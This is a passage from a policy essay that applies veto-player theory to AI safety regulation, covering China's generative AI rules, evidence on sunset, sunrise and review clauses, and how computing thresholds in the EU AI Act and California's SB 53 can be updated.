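The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI services on April 11, 2023. The final Interim Measures took effect on August 15, four months later. They mainly cover chatbot output to the public, particularly about politics, so they only partly overlap with safety rules for frontier models. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

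The agency's draft was considerably stricter than the final text:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in China |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
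| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No specific amounts |

The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final version, including the ministries responsible for science and industry. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam and argued that Chinese ministries and provinces of equal rank can't give one another orders, so major decisions need consensus. On this view, ministries that wanted a strong AI industry acted as hidden veto players and made the regulator loosen its rules.

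A simpler explanation is that the regulator loosened its rules because its superiors wanted growth, which would have led to the same text. On April 28, 2023, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI. Companies and academics had also criticized the draft during the public consultation. Since the leadership can overrule any ministry, a ministry has a veto only on questions that the leadership doesn't care enough to settle.

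Sun (2026), in *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, locates the friction in supervision, after the rules are made. Joint rulemaking helps Chinese agencies agree on policy, but having several departments supervise the same companies makes coordination and compliance more burdensome. Regional governments can add to the friction. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations to promote their AI industries in 2022, and a city competing for AI companies has little reason to be strict with them. That weakens a national rule without blocking it, so these cities are better described as reluctant enforcers than as veto players.

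A general AI law has made much less progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. The government has instead regulated one use at a time, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content from September 2025. It also added a short article on AI to its cybersecurity law. Disagreement among ministries could explain this approach, but so could a preference for small steps. Sun cites an argument that small steps let China adapt to new technology without stifling it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without records of the internal debate.

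### Why few vetoes should mean more variety

A government with one veto player can change policy sharply or not at all, so Tsebelis's theory implies that results should vary more among systems with few veto players, and more over time within each of those systems.

If the business party and the safety party from the earlier example took turns governing alone, the rule would jump between 4 and 9 at every change of government. If they had to govern together with a rule of 8 in force, it would stay at 8. The record of presidential orders resembles the first arrangement. Britain's government has made no change for 29 months, while China adopted a rule in four months, and together they also fit the prediction that outcomes will vary.

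These three cases only weakly support the theory, because a theory that allows for both quick action and no action is hard to contradict with so few. A convincing test would need dozens of systems with one veto player and dozens with several. Better evidence is that the abrupt changes came where the theory allows them, and that no system with several veto players has both adopted and abolished a binding frontier rule within 15 months.

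### Vetoes as a way of keeping promises

Vetoes can also benefit the people they constrain. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes the classic argument. Before 1688, English kings sometimes failed to repay their loans, so lenders were wary of them. After the Glorious Revolution, the king could not change the terms without the consent of Parliament, which represented many of the lenders' interests. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government could borrow far more because it had lost the power to break its promises, although war with France also gave it a strong reason to borrow.

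Companies need similar trust in an AI rule before they will spend money on complying with it. Developers who agree to Trump's voluntary reviews know that the next president could end the reviews in January 2029. A rule that several players must agree to remove is better protected against a change of government, a brief loss of public interest, or a lobbyist who has persuaded one minister. In the EU's 2026 amendment, for example, Parliament saved the database duty that the Commission had proposed to scrap. Before a rule exists, the same vetoes help lobbyists block it, as they helped Swiss doctors.

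Vetoes also protect bad rules. Suppose an AI rule does 10 a year of good if the danger is real and 6 a year of harm if it isn't. A government acting alone would drop the good rule in four years out of ten, because of elections or passing moods, and the bad one in eight years out of ten. Locking in the rule therefore gains 4 a year on average if the rule is good and loses 4.8 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile only if the rule has more than about a 55 percent chance of being good.

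People who are confident about the danger will find that test easy to pass, while people who think early AI laws are mostly guesswork won't. The answer also depends on the type of rule. A duty to report incidents costs little and produces evidence, so locking it in is a good bet even at low odds. A detailed testing procedure written for today's models is a worse bet because it can become useless even if the danger is real. By this reasoning, Biden's reporting duty deserved more protection than an executive order could give it.

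## Evidence on sunset clauses

A sunset clause removes the protection that vetoes give an existing rule, because the rule lapses unless it is renewed. Members of the first US Congress argued about this in 1789 before setting an expiry date for a law on import duties. Some saw no need for one because a later Congress could repeal the law. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) reports that Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal.

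### How an expiry date changes the bargain

In the three-party example, the safety party wrote a rule of about 8 when the parties wanted 4, 6 and 9. If that rule expires, the business party compares each renewal with 0 instead of 8, and will again accept anything up to twice its ideal point.

| Change in what the parties want | Permanent rule | Expiring rule, safety party writes the renewal | Expiring rule, business party writes the renewal |
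|---|---|---|---|
| None (4, 6, 9) | 8 | Just under 8 | 4 |
| All fall by 1 (3, 5, 8) | 8 | Just under 6 | 3 |
| All rise by 1 (5, 7, 10) | 8 | Just under 10 | 5 |
| Business party comes to want no rule (0, 6, 9) | 8 | Lapses | Lapses |

The permanent rule stays at 8 in every row, because some party would veto any change. When every ideal point falls by 1, an expiring rule must drop to 6 or less to be renewed, because the business party now wants a 3. When every ideal point rises by 1, the business party would accept a renewal of up to 10 rather than have no rule.

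Small changes of opinion can therefore alter an expiring rule when they would not alter a permanent one. An expiring rule can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. If the business party writes the renewal, the rule falls from 8 to 4 even if nobody's views have changed. If the business party comes to want no rule, it can end the rule alone, although the other two parties still want a 6 and a 9.

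### Information, bargaining and who gains

Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ legally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Passing a law and later renewing it takes more effort than passing it once. But opponents have little reason to fight for repeal of a law that is about to expire, so its supporters put less effort into defending it. He concludes that neither kind of law clearly takes legislators less effort overall.

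Gersen sees larger differences in what legislators know. They vote on a renewal after they have had time to learn and after the fear that follows a shocking event has had time to fade. An expiry date also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest, because if a company misleads legislators about a danger, they can punish it when the law comes up for renewal. He compares this to venture capital, where investors pay a start-up in stages and can walk away at each one. The argument suits AI well, since developers know far more about their models than legislators do.

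For these reasons Gersen favors temporary laws on newly recognized risks, and he uses terrorism as his test case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. By the time the law passed in 2002, the market in which insurers insure themselves had already recovered a good deal, so the program may have been unnecessary. Congress nevertheless renewed it four times by 2019. Insurers had good reason to want it renewed, and a second vote doesn't help much if the people who care most about it are the program's beneficiaries.

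Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Some of Gersen's own examples support that view. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. Gersen found no comprehensive study of renewals, and he concluded from the cases that Congress renews some provisions and drops others.

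He also points out that a temporary law can produce misleading evidence about itself. Companies rush to use a temporary tax break, so it looks more effective than a permanent one would be. When a temporary law requires expensive changes, companies may do as little as possible until it expires, so it looks less effective. Legislators may then renew a bad law or let a good one lapse. For example, an AI developer facing a two-year testing law might hire consultants to fill in the forms, and the review would find that testing achieved little.

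This problem is smaller when the useful evidence comes from sources other than the law's own operation. Gersen's example is scientific research that continues while the law is in force. Legislators could learn a lot about how dangerous AI models are from two years of incidents and experiments, even if they learned little in that time about how well a testing law works.

Gersen thinks politics explains expiry dates more often than information does. The majority that passes a temporary law decides what a later Congress will have to discuss. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs. The later majority gets an easy chance to rewrite the law, and agencies lose power because they must keep returning to Congress. Interest groups can be expected to offer less money or support for a law that will expire, but legislators can ask them to contribute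 again at each renewal.

### Expiry dates without consequences

The largest experiment with sunset clauses began in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to stop government agencies from outliving their usefulness. The first US state passed a general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. Under a typical law, an agency closed on a set date unless the legislature reviewed it and voted to keep it.

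The results disappointed most observers. The reviews took agencies and legislators a great deal of time, and Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi as judging that only trivial regulations disappeared. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a study from Erasmus University, describes most of these sunsets as rubber-stamped for extension. The reviews have had some effect in Texas, which kept its system and has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others since 1977.

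Texas also shows how a politician can use an expiry date to pursue unrelated goals. In 2017 the board that licenses the state's doctors was about to expire. Nobody wanted doctors to practice without licenses, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, held up the bill to keep the board. He wanted to force a special session on other subjects, including a bill to restrict which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session and the board survived, but the bathroom bill failed.

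Many expiry dates in federal law have no effect. One law typically authorizes funding for a program for a few years, and Congress provides the money in separate yearly bills, which it can keep passing after the authorization expires. The Endangered Species Act's funding authorization ran out in 1992, but Congress still funds the program, and the act's ban on harming protected animals never had an expiry date.

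| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Those with funding that year | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,118 | 422 | $461 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The 2026 figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the 2024 figures from an earlier edition, and the 2022 figures from a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. About 44 percent of the authorizations on the 2022 list had expired more than ten years earlier.

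If the veto players fail to agree, funding continues, so they are under no pressure to reconsider the law. Adler and Walker (2019), in *Delegation and Time*, want Congress to return to regular reauthorization so that it takes more responsibility for what agencies do. An AI law with permanent duties but a temporary budget authorization for the agency would probably end up on the Congressional Budget Office's list of expired authorizations.

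### Surveillance laws

The best evidence that a real expiry date can help legislators act on new information comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after September 11. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under a provision of the act. In November 2014 a bill to end this won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. The provision expired on June 1, 2015, and the next day the Senate passed a similar bill by 67 to 32, although Republicans, who were more likely to support the program, had since taken control of the chamber.

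A federal appeals court had also ruled the program unlawful that May, so the expiry date doesn't fully explain the change. But under a permanent law, 42 senators had been enough to keep the program going. Once the program was about to lapse, its defenders had to accept a weaker version or lose it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, has a more mixed record. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Congress renewed the section without changes in 2012. In 2024 it made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), but the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212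 vote.

Some of the 2024 changes wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell, by the bureau's own count, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching expiry date may have encouraged the bureau to improve its practices before Congress voted. If so, a sunset clause can improve how officials use a law even when legislators change little.

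The next renewal effort failed, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. In April, the House had voted down an 18-month renewal without changes and a five-year renewal with some, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. The House then approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up and Congress passed another short extension, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A third attempt failed in June with opposition from both parties. According to News From The States, a dispute over President Trump's temporary choice to lead the intelligence agencies, unrelated to the text of Section 702, made renewal harder.

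In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to let members vote on reforms. Like the Oregon school officials, the leaders may have expected members to accept the extension they offered because letting Section 702 expire would be worse.

But letting the law lapse wasn't very bad at first. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and that approval outlasts the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can continue until about March 17, 2027. After that, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, and they had almost 350,000 targets in 2025.

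In early December 2026, Section 702 was still lapsed. Intelligence officials had asked Congress to restore it, and a Republican senator told Politico that the aim was to attach it to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill for this. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits. If the reversion point explains the lapse, serious bargaining is likely to start when the court's approval is about to run out.

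### A law that nearly everyone wants to renew

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or one another. It was set to expire after ten years, and renewing it should have been easy because both parties, both chambers and most of the affected industries support doing so.

| Date | What happened to the act |
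|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Expired |
| November 2025 | Revived until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | Expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | Revived until September 30, 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Extended until December 11, 2026 |

The dates come from Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026), and DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

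The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible. He won't support a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul controls a veto point but is not a veto player, because the Senate can pass a law without his vote. Congress has attached short extensions of the act to spending bills to keep it going. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027.

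A permanent law would have given Paul nothing to bargain with. The short extensions left the act's substance unchanged, so the expiry date has not led Congress to update it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group, wants new definitions for threats to AI, such as attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. He told Roll Call that existing members share about as much as before, but the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

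This case is discouraging for AI safety rules. Companies lobby to renew the act because it makes business easier for them. A duty to test models or pay for audits costs companies money, and many would be glad to see it lapse.

### A rule that lapsed

The federal ban on assault weapons, which covered certain semi-automatic guns and large magazines, is a closer parallel. In 1994 its supporters accepted a ten-year limit to win votes, and the House passed the ban by 216 to 214. In 2004 President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, and 52 senators voted to attach one to another gun bill. That bill then failed, and House leaders never held a vote on renewal. Press reports that Gersen cites blamed lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics for the failure to renew the ban.

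This case matches the bottom row of the table in the three-party example. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed 60 senators to repeal it, and they had far fewer. But without the expiry date, the ban might never have passed. The lapse also may not have been a mistake, since a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found no clear effect on gun violence, partly because the ban exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned.

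Supporters have failed to bring the ban back since it expired, because the vetoes that would have blocked its repeal now block its return. An expiry date therefore only interrupts lock-in. The rule is easy to change at that moment, but whatever the parties decide, or fail to decide, is then hard to undo until the next expiry date, if there is one.

Some laws lapse by broad agreement. A 1978 law let courts appoint independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. By 1999 both parties had seen one of their presidents investigated, and Congress let the law expire with few regrets.

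### Which outcome is likeliest

| Law and expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Phone records program, 2015 | Real revision |
| Section 702, 2024 | Real revision |
| Section 702, 2012 | Routine renewal |
| Terrorism insurance, four expiries from 2005 to 2020 | Routine renewal |
| EU rules on scanning messages for child abuse material, 2024 | Short extension of 20 months, while talks on a permanent law continued |
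| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, from 2025 | Short extensions with two lapses |
| Section 702, 2026 | Two short extensions, then a lapse |
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Lapse |
| Independent prosecutors, 1999 | Lapse |
| Hundreds of federal program authorizations | Congress kept paying after expiry |

The table mostly covers famous cases, and people remember fights better than routine renewals, so it can't show how likely each outcome is, but it does suggest when to expect each one. Where few people care about a law, Congress renews it or ignores the expiry date. Where many players can block a renewal and disagree about its terms, the most likely result is a series of short extensions. Nobody has to give up a demand to accept a short extension, so everyone who prefers the rule to no rule can vote for it. The extensions stop when somebody gives way, or when a player who would accept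 having no rule refuses to agree to the next one.

In both cases of real revision, the intelligence agencies and their allies defended the old version and had the most to lose if the law lapsed, so reformers could demand changes. With AI safety rules, people worried about AI would be the ones who needed the law, and those who find it burdensome could demand changes. A sunset clause would therefore tend to weaken a safety duty at renewal, unless new evidence had also alarmed the skeptics.

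### Proposals for AI laws

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, Dickinson's co-author, is the most persistent advocate of expiry dates for AI laws. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, he warns of "zombie laws" that remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. His favorite example is the rule that truck drivers must set out warning triangles when they stop, which makes little sense for driverless trucks. He suggests a clause that would end an AI law after two years unless legislators renewed it.

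In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier warns that legislators may use sunset clauses to win over opponents by promising a careful review that never happens, and that companies may not know whether to prepare for a law that could expire. He wants legislators to write the criteria for renewal into the law and ask independent researchers, such as those at university AI law centers, to judge the results. These measures would help with questions of fact, but they would not have changed Rand Paul's position, because his objection to the cybersecurity act has nothing to do with how well it works.

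Others, including Khan and colleagues, want expiry dates for nearly the opposite reason, which is to let legislators act on AI safety before they fully agree. The draft federal law of June 2026 would have put a three-year limit on its override of state laws but none on developers' safety duties. Each side tends to propose expiry dates for the rules it likes least.

Neither of the AI safety laws in force, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, expires on a set date. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, which does have an expiry date and which Congress has renewed more than 50 times since 1950. But the duty ended because of an election, not because the act expired.

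Utah put a sunset clause in an AI law, though not a safety law as defined here. The 2024 act required businesses to disclose in some situations that customers were dealing with AI, and it was due to expire in May 2025. That spring the legislature narrowed the disclosure duty and extended the law to July 2027. This is the quick revision that Frazier hopes for. However, Republicans held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so the case provides little evidence about what would happen where veto players disagree.

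### Sunset, sunrise and review clauses

Frazier also recommends sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only when certain conditions are met, such as the responsible agency having enough staff. California's privacy agency fell behind in writing the rules for a new privacy law, and a court postponed their enforcement. A sunrise clause would have built that delay into the law.

A sunrise clause is weak because someone controls the conditions for the law to take effect. The Commission originally planned a sunrise clause with a final deadline for the EU's high-risk duties. Caroli objected that companies could gain by slowing the standards down, and this objection applies to any condition that opponents can influence. Legislators who dislike a law could also keep it from starting by refusing to fund the agency.

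A review clause requires someone to reassess a rule while it stays in force. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Act regularly.

| Clause | If the players can't agree | Who has to build a coalition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The rule ends | People who want to keep it | One player ends a useful rule or demands a price for renewing it |
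| Sunrise | The rule starts only if its conditions are met | People who want to change the conditions | Opponents delay the conditions |
| Review | The rule stays | People who want to change it | Legislators ignore the review |

Agency reviews have had uneven results. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text in 90 percent of them. Frazier infers that legislators probably get many statutes wrong too. But the 90 percent figure includes clarifications, which are not corrections, and the agencies may have chosen to review rules they already knew needed work. An agency can also change its own regulation after a review, while a legislature still needs every veto player to agree.

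A review clause therefore gives the players better information but does not change what happens if they disagree. In the three-party example, the permanent rule would stay at 8 in every row of the table unless the review changed the parties' preferences enough for them to agree.

Legislators can also compromise by letting a strict rule expire into a weaker one. Suppose the rule of 8 would fall back to 3, a duty to report incidents, instead of to 0. If the business party came to want no rule, the reporting duty would survive, because the other parties would veto its repeal. But the fallback would also weaken the safety party's position at an ordinary renewal, because the business party would accept nothing above 5, as it did when the country started with a weak rule. Supporters of a strict rule would have to decide whether protection against a complete lapse was worth a weaker rule at ordinary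 renewals.

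## Evidence on rules that regulators can update

Delegation lets a regulator change some details of a law without the new vote by veto players that an expiry date requires. Callander and Krehbiel's model showed why legislators who can't agree on a change may still agree to delegate.

In the three-party example, the parties wanted 4, 6 and 9. If the law let an agency set the strictness, the parties could not reverse any choice between 4 and 9, because every alternative would leave one of them worse off. If the agency chose 2, all three parties would vote to raise the strictness to 4. An agency therefore has the most freedom where the veto players are furthest apart. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to argue that judges and civil servants are more independent in countries with many veto players.

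This makes delegation most useful where laws are hardest to revise, but also riskiest for the legislators who agree to it. An agency sympathetic to the safety party could pick a 9, and one sympathetic to the business party could pick a 4. Legislators can protect themselves by giving the agency a narrower range, such as 6 to 8, but then it can't pick a 5 even if the evidence supports it.

### Why computing thresholds go out of date

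The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses serious risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Legislators like these thresholds because developers have to budget for computing power before training starts. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, a developer should therefore know in advance whether a model will exceed the EU's threshold.

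But computation is only a proxy for danger, and as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed California's.

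Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, about 27 months later a developer could match it with only 10²⁵, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model.

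Raising a threshold spares more ordinary models but also lets more of the dangerous ones escape, and lowering it does the reverse. A regulator therefore cannot fix both the coverage of ordinary models and the omission of dangerous ones by changing the threshold alone.

A rule could instead define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold of one-tenth of the record would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Nobody would need to update the threshold, but as the record rose, a model as dangerous as last year's frontier model could fall outside the rule. Developers also keep their training runs secret, so a company might not know whether its own model was covered.

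A threshold that moves suits a duty to tell the government about new models much better than a duty to prevent a particular harm. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a 2023 proposal, written with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, to make developers register their most advanced models with the government. The threshold would have started just above GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that level, not because models became dangerous there.

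### Who can change the number

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Both chambers and the governor, by passing a new law |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | A state agency, from 2027 |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | 10²⁶ | A Commerce Department official could raise it, but only Congress could lower it |

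California's technology department must send its first yearly recommendation on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but the legislature does not have to act on it. Governor Newsom called adaptability critical in his veto message on SB 1047, yet the definitions in SB 53, which he signed a year later, are harder to update than those in the bill he vetoed.

In the EU, the Commission must change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware (European Commission, *Article 51*). The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, according to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide.

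Delegated acts shift the burden of building a coalition from the Commission to its opponents. An ordinary amendment needs the support of governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population, while blocking a delegated act in the Council takes objections from governments representing 65 percent. If governments with 40 percent of the population wanted a higher threshold and the rest didn't, an ordinary amendment to raise it would fail, but a delegated act raising it would survive. Abstentions count against an ordinary law but help the Commission when the Council votes on a delegated act. In Parliament, an objection needs 361 votes, the same majority as at second reading.

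A few governments or a narrow majority of those voting in Parliament can't block an update. But the Commission gains power, since nobody can change the threshold by delegated act without it.

The threshold also matters less in the EU than in California, because the AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold is as capable or influential as those above it and apply the heavier duties. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. These case-by-case decisions make an outdated threshold less harmful, but they require officials who can judge a model's abilities.

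### Vetoes inside delegation

The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. It has delayed using a delegated power before, even when the law set a deadline. The Biocidal Products Regulation, an EU law on pesticides and disinfectants, required the Commission to define by December 2013 which chemicals disrupt hormones. Industry and some Commission departments worried about the cost of a broad definition, and the Commission let the deadline pass. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the definition in 2017. Article 51 sets no deadline, so a government would find it harder to win a similar case about the AI threshold.

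Other institutions sometimes use their right to object. In February 2019 the Commission used a delegated act to list 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering. The list included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, and the Saudi and US governments protested. All the EU's governments rejected the list within a month. A lower computing threshold would mostly affect American companies and could attract similar pressure.

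Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power over the threshold at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes it, the reverse of a sunset clause. If the power ended, the threshold would stay at the level the Commission last set.

### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) compares eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, on 14 criteria. The four groups of criteria cover whether regulators collect information about a law's effects, what prompts a revision, what regulators can change, and which institutions learn from experience.

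Nearly all of the eight laws require regular reviews, usually every three to five years. But most of the laws let the Commission decide whether a change is appropriate and do not define any measurement that would require one. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. National regulators, who may notice problems first, can only advise it.

Schrepel rates the AI Act above most of the others. It requires yearly reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, and it creates a board of national representatives that can recommend changes but can't make the Commission follow its advice.

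In a shorter article, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel claims that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act's list but can't remove them. This is wrong. Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, an online copy of the provision, shows that the Commission can remove a use on two conditions:

- The use no longer poses significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
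- Removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

Adding a use also has two conditions. The use must belong to one of the eight areas the Act already lists, such as employment or education, and it must be at least as risky as the uses on the list. The procedure can loosen the Act as well as tighten it, though removal may still be harder in practice because opponents could argue that dropping any legal duty reduces protection.

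The same article criticizes the AI Act because the Commission "may" propose amendments in response to new technology. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 112* is "shall, if necessary". Schrepel's underlying point still holds, since the Commission decides what is necessary.

A larger limitation is that Schrepel compares the revisions the laws allow, not how often anyone has revised them. The AI Act's 2026 amendment, for example, did not result from its review clauses. A law rated poorly for adaptability might change quickly if the Commission, governments and Parliament all wanted it to.

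### What the first review changed

The Commission published the first yearly review of the two lists in May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted governments, analyzed 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted through 3,791 incidents from an international database.

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, mostly because they resembled banned practices. The Commission nevertheless proposed no change to the high-risk list. It listed several subjects for monitoring, including chatbots that offer emotional support, AI used in debt collection, and political disinformation.

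The main reason was a lack of experience with duties that had not yet started, and most governments that replied thought it was too early to change anything. The 2026 amendment delayed those duties, and so also delayed the evidence that later reviews would need.

The review identified one gap: the Act did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of people without their consent. The Commission couldn't add a ban by delegated act, because only a new law can change the list of banned practices. Negotiators had already agreed on such a law by the time the review appeared. The review's incident data stopped in May 2025, months before the Grok scandal that pushed Parliament to act.

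This is only one early review, but it suggests that a yearly review adds little when news reaches legislators before it reaches the reviewers. Reviews may be more useful for problems that never make headlines, such as a threshold that slowly goes out of date.

### How fast American agencies revise their rules

A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones, and defend the result in court. White House officials also review major rules. The ossification thesis, which Dickinson uses to argue against AI statutes, is based on these burdens.

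Car safety rules are the classic example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule in 1977 requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, then canceled it in 1981 under a new president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given good enough reasons for canceling it. Procedures that slow the adoption of a rule therefore also slow its removal. Mashaw and Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that such court cases had pushed the agency from writing standards toward recalling defective cars.

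Yackee and Yackee tested the ossification thesis with data on large numbers of rules. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) found that federal agencies issued many rules and did so fairly quickly. Extra procedures were associated with faster completion, although this association faded or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 and again found little sign of a serious slowdown.

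Their results don't settle the question for AI, because most federal rules are routine and nobody fights them. But workplace safety standards cost companies money, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that they had taken more than seven years on average to issue, and one had taken 19. A change in a computing threshold could be routine or contested. Companies would probably welcome a higher threshold and fight a lower one, so an agency might loosen a rule much faster than it could tighten it.

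Export controls on AI chips show how quickly an agency can move when it is exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed new chips that stayed just under one of the limits, and a year later the department rewrote the limits to cover them. In January 2025 the department extended the controls to some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would cancel that rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. A legislature could hardly have moved fast enough to keep up with Nvidia, but its slowness would also have made it hard to drop a new rule within four months.

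### Courts and Congress as second vetoes

Since June 2024, American agencies have had less freedom to reinterpret the laws they enforce. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

Suppose a federal law required developers to test "frontier models" without defining the term. An agency could once have chosen a definition and changed it as the technology developed. Now a court might settle the meaning, which would make judges veto players over updates, because the agency would have to follow the court's definition until Congress or a higher court changed it.

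The ruling left Congress a way around this problem, because a law can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within that power and acted reasonably. A law stating that "the Secretary shall set and update the threshold" is therefore much safer than one that leaves the threshold unstated. But legislators have to agree in advance on which powers to delegate, which brings back some of the bargaining that delegation was supposed to avoid.

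Congress can also cancel a new agency rule by simple majority, without a filibuster, if the president agrees. It has used this power mostly after a change of party in the White House, as in 2017 and 2025. The agency can't then issue a similar rule unless a new law allows it. Canceling an AI testing standard this way could therefore lock the country into having none.

### Triggers written in advance

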